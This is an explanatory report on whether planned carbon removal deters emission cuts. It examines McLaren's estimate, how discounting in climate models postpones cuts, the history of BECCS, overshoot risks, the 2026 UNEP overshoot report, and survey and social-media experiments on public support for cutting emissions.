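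| Greenwashing | A company or government that wants to look green | More about its own record than its audience does | Usually, though careless claims can also mislead |
| Mitigation deterrence | Anyone whose decisions affect emissions | Often little, because the removal may be decades away | No, though some people may promote removal in order to delay cuts |

Deterrence can also result from the combined behaviour of people who do not want it. In *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, Markusson, Buck and colleagues describe a Danish case involving biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. Many groups treated biochar as a climate solution, and together they gave it a large role in national policy. This allowed intensive livestock farming to continue, whether or not any of the groups intended to protect it.

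Researchers disagree about how much of this the concept should include. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers who study individuals' reactions tend to use narrow definitions, which leave out the political and economic setting. Markusson and colleagues, who take the broad view, argue that better information for decision makers will not prevent deterrence, because owners of fossil fuel assets benefit from the expectation of removal.

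Markusson and colleagues anticipate the objection that this changes the subject. They quote the climate engineering researcher David Keith's complaint that the writer Naomi Klein tries to solve capitalism's problems instead of the climate's. They answer that powerful interests helped choose the narrow goals. That may be true, but a broad definition makes it harder to say what evidence would count against deterrence.

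### McLaren's estimate: removal that replaces cuts and then fails

*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) estimates how much additional carbon could end up in the air between 2020 and 2100 if the world aimed for 1.5°C and deterrence took every form he identified. The estimates are in gigatonnes of carbon (GtC), each equal to about 3.67 Gt of CO2.

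He first considered removal that replaces emission cuts and then fails. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C, the IPCC found that pathways with little or no overshoot used 71–281 GtC of removal by 2100. A 2019 comparison of models that included air capture as well as BECCS gave 164–327 GtC. Only part of this removal replaces cuts. The rest balances residual emissions that are hard to avoid, so its failure would add to warming but would not count as deterrence.

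McLaren put the share that replaces cuts at 70%, based on two calculations. In one, he took an ambitious scenario that needs only 46 GtC of removal, all from forests, and compared it with the IPCC's median of 199 GtC. The difference is 77% of the median. In the other, he used studies that ran the same models with and without removal, and arrived at 66%. (The totals that McLaren gives in his supplement, 166 out of 273 GtC, work out at 61%.)

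McLaren cites a 2017 study that modelled how the European Union could cut its emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Without BECCS, emissions from buildings fell by 87% and those from industry by 78%. With BECCS removing about 0.8 Gt of CO2 a year, they fell by only 36% and 65%. Including transport, the lost cuts came to almost 0.7 Gt a year, so nearly 90% of the removal replaced emissions cuts instead of adding to them.

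The 77% figure depends on whether the ambitious scenario is achievable. Bourban notes in *Overshoot and recover?* (2026) that rapid and drastic emission cuts can greatly reduce or even avoid the need for removal. If governments would never make such cuts, more of the planned removal adds to emission cuts rather than replacing them.

Applying the 70% share to the lowest and highest amounts of removal gives 50 and 229 GtC. McLaren assumed that all this removal fails. It might never happen, or the carbon might return to the air through leaks, forest fires or the burning of fuels made from captured CO2. He accepted that complete failure may seem unlikely, but pointed to the records of fusion power and carbon capture. If half the removal worked, the range would be 25–115 GtC.

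### Rebounds and side effects

McLaren then estimated the emissions that removal projects could cause indirectly. He put these at 25–134 GtC, from two sources.

The larger source is enhanced oil recovery. McLaren used an estimate that injecting CO2 could recover another 470–1,070 billion barrels of oil worldwide. Injection would store about 300 kg of CO2 per barrel, but producing and burning the oil would emit 493–570 kg. Across all the barrels, the difference comes to 25–79 GtC.

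The other source is land clearing. When farmers grow energy crops on existing fields, others may clear forests to grow the food those fields used to supply. McLaren assumed that this cancels 10–20% of the carbon that BECCS removes. BECCS removes between 0 and 273 GtC in the IPCC's pathways, so the loss is at most about 55 GtC.

The oil figure assumes that every additional barrel adds to world consumption. If half the oil displaced other oil, net emissions would be 247–285 kg a barrel, less than the 300 kg stored, so this rebound would disappear. McLaren also notes that if the world builds little BECCS, there may not be enough captured CO2 for even the lower oil figure. But he left out some possible rebounds, such as the economic growth that public spending on removal might cause.

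### Cuts forgone because of imagined removal

The largest part of McLaren's central estimate comes from emissions cuts that people skip because they vaguely expect somebody to remove the carbon later. In his example, volunteers plant trees expected to absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. Together they would emit 400 tonnes, while the trees would absorb at most 100. Each decision can seem reasonable to the person who makes it, so the skipped cuts can exceed all the removal that anyone has promised.

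McLaren found no measurements of this effect, so he used cost as a stand-in. Advocates often suggest that removal will cost less than $100 per tonne of CO2. A company facing a more expensive cut might therefore prefer to wait. He assumed that everyone does, and calculated:

*forgone cuts = cuts that cost over $100 − emissions the 1.5°C budget allows − planned removal*

He started from the RCP6.0 scenario, in which the world emits about 1,087 GtC between 2020 and 2100. Based on a 2007 IPCC report, he assumed that half of this, about 543 GtC, would cost more than $100 per tonne of CO2 to avoid. The carbon budget for 1.5°C allows 80–176 GtC of emissions, and planned removal covers another 71–281 GtC. Subtracting both from the 543 GtC leaves between about 182 GtC (with the smaller budget and the most removal) and 297 GtC (with the larger budget and the least removal).

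This result is very sensitive to the 2007 cost estimate, which projected costs for 2030 before solar and wind power became cheap. If 40% of the cuts, rather than half, cost more than $100, the range falls to about 74–188 GtC. The result is just as sensitive to the baseline. Under RCP8.5, a scenario with much higher emissions, McLaren calculated 709–823 GtC but left this out of his total. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) supports that choice, finding that the spread of renewable energy has made the highest-warming scenarios less plausible.

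### The total in carbon and in degrees

McLaren added the three parts together. More planned removal means that more can fail, but it also leaves fewer expensive cuts for people to skip. He therefore combined the low figures for failure and rebounds with the high figure for forgone cuts, and the high figures for failure and rebounds with the low figure for forgone cuts.

| Additional carbon in the air by 2100 (GtC) | Low case | Central case | High case |
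|---|---|---|---|
| Removal replaces cuts and fails | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Rebounds and side effects | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Cuts forgone for imagined removal | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total, as published (with rounding) | 371 | 444 | 545 |

The total equals about 1,360–2,000 Gt of CO2, or 31 to 46 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. To convert it to degrees, McLaren used the IPCC's range for warming per 1,000 GtC, 0.73°C to 2.57°C, which gives 0.27–1.40°C of additional warming. The middle value of 1.65°C gives 0.6–0.9°C.

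The widely quoted 1.4°C therefore requires both the highest emissions and the most sensitive climate. McLaren also cites a narrower, observation-based range for the climate's sensitivity, with an upper limit of 2.0°C per 1,000 GtC. At that limit, the highest emissions would cause about 1.1°C of warming.

The high case also appears to count some carbon twice. McLaren assumed 327 GtC of planned removal when he calculated failures, but subtracted only 281 GtC when he calculated forgone cuts. Using 327 GtC in both calculations lowers the forgone cuts to about 136 GtC, the total to about 499 GtC, and the maximum warming from 1.4°C to about 1.3°C. McLaren also gives a total of 513 GtC for a high case that uses only the IPCC's removal figures, which avoids the mismatch.

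Failure and rebounds are also hard to count in the same total. If nobody builds the removal plants, they supply no CO2 to oil fields, and if the plants work as planned, there is no failure to count. Leaving out one or the other gives totals between 287 and 411 GtC across the three cases, or 0.5–0.7°C at the middle sensitivity. McLaren acknowledges the tension and replies that both could happen if companies built plants that later fell short. That is possible, but it is a narrower case than readers would assume from the published total.

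A more basic problem is that McLaren counted every expensive cut needed for 1.5°C that planned removal does not cover. Many governments would probably have skipped some of those cuts because of the expense, even if they had never considered removal. He notes that existing targets fall short of even what 2°C requires. Under the 2018 definition, cuts skipped because of expense are not deterrence, just as the planning disputes in the earlier example were not. The calculation gives the amount of carbon that deterrence could affect, but nobody knows how much of it deterrence would add.

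McLaren also left out ways removal could encourage cuts. People who believe the carbon budget is still within reach might try harder, and research on air capture might make carbon capture at factories cheaper. He focused on the bad outcomes because nobody can reverse a missed cut later. That is a sensible way to plan for a risk, but it produces a high estimate.

### How later authors use the estimate

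McLaren called his result a "plausible worst-case" and wrote that he was estimating the potential scale of deterrence, not its likelihood. Later writers have repeated his figure, but not always with the assumptions behind it. For example, Global Tipping Points' *Carbon dioxide removal* (2023) reports that deterrence could add as much as 1.4°C, without mentioning that this assumes total failure and an unusually sensitive climate.

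*Beyond 'doing both'* states that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3–1.5°C, and credits the range to McLaren and to a 2021 modelling study by Grant and colleagues. McLaren's own range ends at 1.4°C. The wording also suggests that the effect is already under way, whereas McLaren added up what might happen by 2100. The range is useful as a warning that the effect could be large, but it doesn't measure how much removal plans have delayed emissions cuts so far.

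The expectations behind the estimate persist. In The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (2026), every scenario classed as consistent with the Paris Agreement increases both conventional removal, such as forests, and newer methods by a billion tonnes or more in 2050.

McLaren's starting point, however, is out of date. He took his main removal figures from pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C. According to JPI Climate, researchers no longer consider those pathways attainable. McLaren noted in 2020 that his figures exclude scenarios with a high overshoot, so they may understate how much removal governments would need. An update would probably have to assume more removal that could fail, but also lower starting emissions and fewer cuts that cost over $100.

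## Why climate models postpone emission cuts when future removal is allowed

McLaren took his figures for planned removal from integrated assessment models. These simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate, and researchers use them to find cheap paths to a climate target. Because of how the models add up costs, the cheapest path usually includes fewer emission cuts today when modellers allow carbon removal later in the century.

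### How a model finds the cheapest path

Many of the models behind the IPCC's scenarios work in roughly four steps:

1. The modellers enter assumptions about population, economic growth and demand for things like heating and transport.
2. They list the available technologies, with a cost for each in every decade and a limit on how fast it can spread.
3. They set a target, often a carbon budget for the whole period to 2100.
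4. The software searches for the mix of technologies that meets demand, stays within the budget and has the lowest total cost after discounting.

If *r* is the discount rate and *t* the number of years from now, the software minimises

*the sum over all years of: cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t*

on the condition that

*the sum over all years of: (emissions − removals) ≤ the carbon budget*

Discounting means counting a later cost as smaller than the same cost today. Economists give two main reasons. Money invested now earns a return, so a company can cover a $300 bill in 2070 by setting aside much less today. People in 2070 will also probably be richer, so paying $300 should hurt them less.

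These models discount future spending, so money spent removing a tonne of CO2 in 2070 counts for less than the same amount spent cutting a tonne in 2026. The two tonnes count equally towards the carbon budget. Postponing the work can therefore lower a path's total discounted cost even if the removal costs more than the cut it replaces.

Suppose a factory could avoid a tonne of CO2 today for $100, and that removing a tonne in 2070 will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5%, the removal has a present cost of $300 ÷ 1.05^44, or about $35, so postponing the cut is cheaper. At 2%, the present cost is about $126, so cutting now is cheaper.

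| Discount rate | What $300 in 2070 counts as in 2026 | The $100 cut today | Removal cost in 2070 below which waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $194 | Made | $155 |
| 2% | $126 | Made | $239 |
| 3% | $82 | Postponed | $367 |
| 5% | $35 | Postponed | $856 |

At discount rates above about 2.5%, future removal appears cheaper than the emission cut. At 5%, removal could cost more than eight times as much as the cut and still appear cheaper after discounting.

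The same arithmetic sets the carbon price in these models. On the cheapest path, the price rises each year by the discount rate, because otherwise moving a cut from one year to another would save money. If anyone could buy unlimited removal for $300 a tonne in 2070, the price in 2026 could not exceed $35 a tonne at a 5% discount rate, and companies would skip every cut that cost more. Modellers usually limit how fast removal can grow, which weakens the effect but does not eliminate it.

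Johannes Emmerling and colleagues (2019) measured the discount rate's effect in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*. For a budget of 1,000 Gt of CO2, lowering the rate from 5% to 2% raised the present carbon price from $21 to $55 a tonne and reduced the temporary overshoot of the budget from 46% to 16%. They recommended lower rates than modellers normally use, partly out of fairness to later generations.

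Under the investment argument for discounting, a $300 bill in 2070 is equivalent to $35 today only if somebody invests the $35 and keeps it to pay the bill. Governments that postpone cuts don't normally set up such a fund, so people in 2070 would inherit the bill without the invested money.

### How BECCS entered the scenarios

*Managing Climate Risk* (2001), by Michael Obersteiner and colleagues, proposed BECCS as a kind of insurance, for use if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Modellers added it to their lists of technologies during the 2000s, and it soon became part of the cheapest way to meet a target even if the climate behaved as expected.

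BECCS does very well in this kind of model because a plant sells electricity or fuel and also earns the carbon price on every tonne it stores. Since the carbon price rises at the discount rate, it can reach hundreds of dollars a tonne late in the century, when a plant may earn more from removal than from electricity.

In 2007, climate scientists were choosing a standard set of scenarios for the next IPCC assessment and wanted one with very low warming. Detlef van Vuuren's group in the Netherlands had produced a candidate that used BECCS. A panel checked that other models could reproduce such a path, and the candidate then became RCP2.6, the set's low scenario. Climate scientists around the world used it to study what the world would be like with about 2°C of warming.

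By the time of the IPCC's 2014 report, scenarios that met low targets usually relied on BECCS. In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of 116 scenarios with a good chance of staying below 2°C had net negative emissions in the second half of the century. Governments drew on this research when they agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, although no commercial power station was using BECCS at the time.

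The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C showed that the amount of carbon removal in a pathway depends heavily on the modellers' choices. Its four illustrative pathways used BECCS to remove between zero and 1,191 Gt of CO2 by 2100. The pathway without BECCS assumed that the world would need much less energy, and still relied on new forests to take up CO2.

### Anderson and Peters' objection

Kevin Anderson of the University of Manchester and Glen Peters of the Norwegian research centre CICERO objected to this reliance in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). They argued that the scenarios assumed a technology that hardly existed, on a scale that could require cropland one to two times the size of India. BECCS would also have the same problems as carbon capture at coal plants, along with those of growing, drying and transporting the fuel.

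Anderson and Peters' main argument was that relying on BECCS would cause at most a small and temporary overshoot if it worked, but if it failed, the world would already have emitted the CO2 and built the power stations and roads that go with it. They therefore called negative emissions "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" rather than an insurance policy. It was unjust because poorer people and later generations would suffer most if removal failed, yet had no say in the decision to rely on it. Anderson and Peters still supported research on removal, but wanted governments to plan their emission cuts as if it would not work at scale.

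One reply from modellers and engineers was that a scenario describes what would have to happen for the world to meet a target, and does not predict or recommend it. That is true of a single scenario. But when 101 of 116 scenarios contain the same technology, a minister who reads the summary can easily conclude that warming can be kept to 2°C and not learn that this depends on the technology.

A second reply was that leaving removal out would have made the targets look unreachable or extremely expensive. In the IPCC's 2014 report, excluding CCS (and BECCS with it) raised the cost of a target near 2°C by an average of 138% in the models that could still meet it. Limiting wind and solar power raised the cost by just 6%, but that figure is now outdated because wind and solar became much cheaper than most modellers had expected. The models of that time therefore probably overstated how much the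 world needed BECCS.

Klaus Lackner, who works on air capture, and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science* that calling removal a gamble would push useful options aside. Anderson and Peters had not asked for that, since a government can fund removal without counting on it in its emissions plans. It is less clear whether governments can keep funding and planning separate in practice.

The most useful reply was to change the scenarios. *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, 2019) proposed fixing the peak of warming first and treating any later cooling as a separate choice. In a scenario built this way, removal in 2080 cannot make up for emissions in 2030. The most ambitious scenarios in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* now phase out fossil fuels, end deforestation and reduce energy demand so that less removal is needed.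 They still end with net negative emissions because the carbon budget for 1.5°C is nearly used up.

### Successive promises and successive targets

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson place BECCS in a longer series of promised technologies. They divide climate policy since the late 1980s into five phases. In each, governments expressed their goal in a new way, researchers built models to match, and new technologies were promised as a way to make the goal affordable.

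| Phase | How governments expressed the goal | Main technological promises |
|---|---|---|
| Around the Rio summit, 1992 | Stabilising the climate | Energy efficiency, carbon sinks such as forests, nuclear power |
| Around the Kyoto summit, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Around the Copenhagen summit, 2009 | A limit on the concentration of CO2 in the air | Carbon capture combined with bioenergy |
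| Early 2010s | A cumulative carbon budget | BECCS and other carbon removal |
| From the Paris summit, 2015 | A limit on temperature | More removal, and possibly solar geoengineering |

McLaren and Markusson argue that each new promise of a technology made delay easier to defend, and that models continued to include promised technologies after companies had failed to deliver them. The change from percentage cuts to temperature limits also made delay easier to defend. A country that has promised a percentage cut by 2012 misses its target if it delays the cut past that year. A temperature limit for 2100 leaves most of a century in which somebody might remove the excess carbon dioxide, and a model with a carbon budget can calculate how much removal that would take.

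A sequence like this cannot show that the promises caused the delay. Rising emissions also encouraged new promises, because the targets stayed fixed or became stricter and modellers needed ever larger contributions from new technology to meet them. McLaren and Markusson's term "co-evolution" allows for influence in both directions. Some of the promises were also partly kept, as energy efficiency improved a great deal and nuclear power has prevented a lot of coal burning. The pattern fits carbon capture and BECCS better than it fits the first row of the table.

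### What uncertainty about removal does to the cheapest path

The standard scenarios also favour delay because the modellers decide in advance whether removal will be available, and the software then plans the 2020s as if this were certain. Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, tested how much that certainty affects the results.

The researchers used the global model TIAM-Grantham, with BECCS, air capture and new forests as the removal options. They set carbon budgets for 2018–2100 of 800 Gt and 1,170 Gt of CO2, which correspond to about 1.75°C and 2°C of warming. They left out 1.5°C because they wanted to compare paths with and without removal, and the model would have had great difficulty meeting that target without it.

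In the first set of runs, everything was certain. The table shows the results for 1.75°C.

| Discount rate | CO2 emissions in 2030, with removal | Without removal | Fossil share of final energy in 2030, with removal | Without removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 Gt | 10.7 Gt | 56% | 33% |
| 3% | 24.2 Gt | 11.4 Gt | 61% | 35% |
| 5% | 28.6 Gt | 12.1 Gt | 65% | 37% |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% adds 8.5 Gt to emissions in 2030 if removal is available later, but only 1.4 Gt if it is not. Without removal, emissions must fall steeply to stay within the carbon budget whatever the discount rate, so few cuts can be postponed.

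Without removal, emissions would have to fall by 11–12% every year, which would be very hard to achieve. In 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, fossil emissions fell by about 5%. The cost of cutting emissions would peak at 5–6% of world GDP in the mid-2030s and average about 3% over the century, compared with 1% with removal. Modellers who include removal are trying to solve a real problem that critics of the practice sometimes overlook.

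In the second set of runs, removal either became available after 2030 or failed completely, and the software had to set a plan for the 2020s before the outcome was revealed. With a 20% chance of failure, the best plan for 1.75°C cut 2030 emissions to about 12 Gt, some 17 Gt lower than when removal was certain and about the same as when it was ruled out. Across both temperature targets, the additional cut ranged from 3 to 17 Gt.

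A 20% risk that removal fails changes the plan almost as much as certain failure because the model has to meet its target. If emissions fall slowly in the 2020s and removal then fails, no combination of technologies can meet the 1.75°C budget, so the model must avoid that outcome however unlikely it is. At 2°C, the target can still be reached if removal fails, though doing so is expensive, and the plan changes less. The 17 Gt figure is therefore right for a government that treats 1.75°C as an absolute limit, while one that would accept 1.8°C if things went badly would hedge less.

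In the third set, Grant and colleagues made the planners short-sighted. Four stories followed from whether the planners of the 2020s had counted on removal and whether it arrived:

- **They count on removal and it keeps failing.** Every decade, planners expect large-scale removal in the next one. Total emissions exceed the 1.75°C budget by more than 400 Gt, and the world ends up about 0.3°C above the target. Across the two targets, the excess is 0.2–0.3°C.
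- **They count on it, it fails, and they correct course after 2030.** For 1.75°C, it is already too late.
- **They do not count on it, it arrives, and they relax.** Fossil fuel use can then stay level for about 40 years before it declines.
- **They do not count on it, it arrives, and they keep cutting anyway.** Removal takes out another 825 Gt, and warming in 2100 is about 1.2°C. This costs about 20% more than meeting the 1.75°C target without any removal.

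The 0.3°C is much smaller than the upper end of McLaren's 2020 estimate, 1.4°C. This is partly because Grant and colleagues' planners keep cutting emissions each decade, but too slowly, whereas McLaren added up every cut that people might skip.

In the 2020s, governments have cut emissions more slowly than in any of these runs, even those that postpone cuts and rely on later removal. With emissions at 43.3 Gt in 2026, the world would have to cut them by a third in four years just to reach the 28.6 Gt in the least demanding path in the table. The models may have made delay seem acceptable, and several national climate plans do count on removal, but most of the gap between the scenarios and actual emissions needs another explanation.

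### Overshoot

A carbon budget for 2100 limits cumulative net emissions only at that date. A path can exceed the budget in 2050 and still comply if enough removal follows, and the cheapest path often does this when the discount rate is high. Overshoot therefore became common in the scenarios long before it was unavoidable.

In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues object to the impression that anyone can control an overshoot path. The IPCC's "high overshoot" category covers paths that exceed 1.5°C by 0.1°C to 0.3°C, but those numbers describe the median outcome. The same emissions could cause considerably more warming.

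Schleussner and colleagues took a path on which emissions reach net zero around mid-century and, at the median, warming peaks close to 1.5°C with no need for net removal afterwards. They ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with what scientists know about the climate, and calculated how much net removal would be needed in each version to bring warming back to 1.5°C in 2100. The middle half of the results ran from zero to 400 Gt, so in a quarter of the runs the world would need to remove more than 400 Gt.

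They also object that removal may not undo all the effects of an overshoot. Even if the global temperature falls again, regional climates may not return to what they were. In one of the two detailed models they examined, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time during the overshoot and later warmed again, because the ocean current that carries heat northwards weakened and then recovered. Some effects, such as sea-level rise, can't be reversed on any timescale that matters to people living on a coast. The possibility that temperatures will fall in 2090 is also of little help to a town planning its sea wall today.

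Schleussner and colleagues still want the world to build several hundred gigatonnes of removal capacity as protection against a bad climate outcome, which is close to Obersteiner's original idea. They also find that falling temperatures would limit long-term sea-level rise better than stable ones. A government cannot use the same capacity to save money on emission cuts, because capacity committed to offsetting its planned emissions is not available in an emergency. One weakness of the calculation, which they acknowledge, is that there is little data for simple climate models on how the climate responds to net removal.

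### The UN report of September 2026

In *Limiting Overshoot*, released on 2 September 2026, the UN Environment Programme made overshoot followed by removal its recommended path, which it calls "overshoot, peak and decline". According to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, the report describes this path as "the best remaining option", not as an acceptable one.

News coverage has sometimes blurred the difference between carbon capture and the carbon removal that the report relies on. Aronoff (2026), in *Carbon Capture Won't Save Us Anytime Soon*, writes that the report depends on massive amounts of carbon capture and storage, and uses Chevron's Gorgon plant as an illustration. But the cooling in the report's pathway has to come from removing carbon dioxide from the air, which a capture plant like Gorgon does not do. Aronoff's warning against counting on the technology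 still applies, because BECCS and air capture need the same kind of storage that has given Chevron so much trouble.

SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C* quotes the UNEP report's finding that even optimistic growth in removal is unlikely to lower temperatures by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. Planting and managing forests for 100 years would lower them by only a tenth of a degree, even if fossil emissions and deforestation stopped today. Just keeping CO2 emissions at net zero could fill the estimated storage capacity of the world's sedimentary basins by 2200.

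The report estimates that a return to 1.5°C this century is realistic only if warming peaks at no more than about 1.8°C. It also finds that warming would reach at least 1.8°C even if every country kept all its pledges, including those for net zero. That leaves no margin for a broken pledge or a more sensitive climate. At the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt of CO2, going from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would require removing a net total of about 670 Gt. Spread over the second half of the century, that is more than 13 Gt a year, on top of the removal needed to balance residual emissions.

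Removal on this scale would also be expensive. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* estimates that, in a path with very high overshoot, removal could take 20–40% of all spending on the energy system from 2050, a level it describes as probably unsustainable. A model's total discounted cost obscures this expense because discounting gives so little weight to costs after 2050.

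According to UNEP's annual emissions report, published in October, even the smallest overshoot, with warming peaking at 1.7–1.8°C, would require emissions to fall 18% below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45% by 2035 (Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 2026). Under current pledges, they would fall by only 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

Critics of *Limiting Overshoot* mostly object to what it leaves out. Climate Analytics, in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), complains that the report barely mentions phasing out fossil fuels. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, argues that governments have a legal duty to phase them out and should not gamble on removal (CIEL, 2026). Dyke (2026), in *Overshoot should mark the end of the road for supposed 'policy relevance'*, praises much of the report, including its message that removal cannot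 substitute for emission cuts now, but faults it for not explaining how the world got into this position.

UNEP puts emission cuts first and, as Argus Media notes, warns governments and businesses against carbon lock-in. Critics still worry that readers will remember the promise of a return to 1.5°C and forget the conditions. Much the same happened with the 2014 BECCS scenarios, even though their assumptions were stated openly.

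### A backstop that lowers the carbon tax

The models discussed so far all take a climate target as given and calculate the cheapest way to meet it. Other economic models have no fixed target and compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. In these models, the best carbon tax equals the damage from one more tonne of emissions. A future backstop can reduce present cuts here too.

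*The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) studies this with a model of the economy and financial markets, using solar geoengineering as the backstop instead of carbon removal. A put option limits its owner's losses by giving them the right to sell something at a fixed price, and geoengineering similarly limits the damage from warming. If somebody is going to mask much of the future warming, a tonne emitted today does less harm, so the best carbon tax is lower. Fossil fuel companies become more valuable, emissions rise and the move to clean energy slows.

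The protection comes with a danger that Hartzmark and Shue call "ecological debt", the warming that geoengineering hides. Reflective particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within one to two years, whereas CO2 stays for centuries, so if the spraying stopped, the hidden warming would arrive almost at once. Hartzmark and Shue compare a world without geoengineering, one where it continues for certain, and one where it might stop.

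The results for the third world rest on these assumptions:

- Deployment begins once the concentration of CO2 passes a known threshold, because a country suffering badly from heat would act alone if others did not.
- The spraying has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, or about 22% over 50 years, and nobody can restart it.
- A stop permanently lowers productivity. The loss grows with the hidden warming and reaches 12.5% at a CO2 concentration of 800 parts per million (ppm), compared with 427 ppm at the model's starting point.
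- Large-scale carbon removal does not exist until a breakthrough, whose chances depend partly on how much money inventors could make from it.

With these settings, the prospect of geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax today by about 3.4% and raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5%. The effect is much larger if deployment starts earlier. The effect on the tax can reverse later, when CO2 concentrations are high, because each extra tonne then makes it more catastrophic if geoengineering stops. The best tax is then higher than it would be without geoengineering.

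The backstop also holds back research on its replacement, carbon removal, which is the only technology that can clear the ecological debt. Lower carbon prices make removal less profitable to invent. In the main version of the model, once deployment begins, geoengineering holds back removal research until CO2 reaches 706 ppm. At that concentration, total warming would be about 3.1°C by the model's formula, including the warming that geoengineering hides.

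Hartzmark and Shue nevertheless find that people are better off with geoengineering in the main version of the model and in many variations. People can be worse off with it if a stop is very likely and does great damage even at moderate concentrations of CO2. In this model, a lower carbon tax is the right response for a planner who knows the odds and cares about everyone, just as it is sensible for the factory to buy removal for $250 instead of making a $400 cut.

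Hartzmark and Shue suggest that expecting geoengineering may help explain why actual carbon taxes are so low. A 3.4% reduction can explain very little of that, since many countries have no carbon tax at all. The model supports the narrower claim that a backstop can slow the move to clean energy even when nobody is careless or dishonest about it. Real governments know the odds far less well than the planner in the model, and they answer mainly to current voters.

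## Evidence on whether people, companies and governments cut less

Modellers can compare emissions in the same simulated world with and without carbon removal, but researchers who study mitigation deterrence have no record of what real people, companies and governments would have emitted if nobody had ever proposed removal.

Simple comparisons of emissions are a misleading test of whether planning to remove carbon makes governments cut less. Many large economies adopted net-zero targets between 2019 and 2021, but comparing their emissions before and after doesn't isolate the effect of those targets. In the same few years, solar panels got cheaper, a pandemic closed offices and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because the countries differ in other ways. Suppose a country that plans a lot of removal cuts its emissions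 by 10%, and one that plans none cuts them by 30%. If the first country has a large cattle industry, whose emissions are hard to cut, that may explain the whole gap. It may also be why the country plans so much removal, since a government that finds cuts difficult has more reason to count on it.

Researchers have therefore had to work with indirect evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers can observe | What they still have to guess |
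|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Answers from people who read about removal and from people who did not, with chance deciding who reads what | Whether a different answer leads to a different vote or purchase |
| Laboratory game | What players pay to prevent a simulated disaster, with and without a technical fix | Whether voters and ministers behave like players with a dollar at stake |
| Workshop or interview | Why informed people expect delay | How often those reasons decide anything |
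| Plans and targets | Emissions that a government or company intends to leave uncut | Whether it would have cut them without removal |
| Case study | The order of events and the arguments people used | What would have happened otherwise |

### Experiments on the public

Survey experiments come closest to the missing comparison. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults online. Some first read about carbon removal in general, BECCS, air capture or reforestation. Reading about any of the first three made people see climate change as less of a threat, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies that cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect, and it increased conservatives' support for cuts. According to the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, the team concluded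 that knowing about removal could put emission cuts at risk.

That "yes" refers to an indirect effect, which is a weaker result than it sounds:

*total effect = direct effect + (change in perceived threat × effect of perceived threat on support)*

Suppose a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and each lost point of threat lowers support by half a point. The indirect effect is then −0.1 points. If the text also raises support by 0.1 points in another way, perhaps by making the problem look solvable, average support stays the same. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found direct effects that partly offset the indirect one in some cases. Participants were randomly assigned to texts but not to levels of perceived threat, so the link from threat to support is a correlation. With about 200 people in each group, an experiment like this will often fail to detect a difference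 in support smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The same four researchers returned to the question in *Moral hazard or not?* (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2022), which reports two experiments, one of them part of a national survey on energy. In the second experiment, people read about carbon removal, about climate damage such as heat waves and floods, about both, or about neither. Reading about removal made little difference to how risky they thought climate change was or to their support for cutting emissions, whether or not they had also read about the damage. Sol Hart said any such effects "are likely to be very small" (Ford School, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, 2022).

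On social media, researchers can study much larger samples and also observe what people do. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran three experiments through the Facebook page of a large American environmental group, with about 340,000 users in total. The first tested only solar geoengineering. The other two included carbon removal and showed advertisements to users interested in the environment. In the second experiment, about 91,000 users saw an invitation to sign up for the group's newsletter. The table gives the share who signed up.

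| What the advertisement told users | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on cutting emissions (no mention of removal) | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal leaves the root cause in place, so focus on cutting emissions | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal limits climate change without emission cuts, so explore it | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Among liberals and moderates, the drops in sign-ups are large and statistically significant. Of every 10,000 liberals, 206 signed up after the plain message and 132 after the one that warned against being distracted by removal. Merk and Wagner still call their overall finding null because the effects were not consistent across the experiments. When they asked another 82,000 or so users to "like" the group's page instead, the warning about removal made no significant difference to liberals or moderates.

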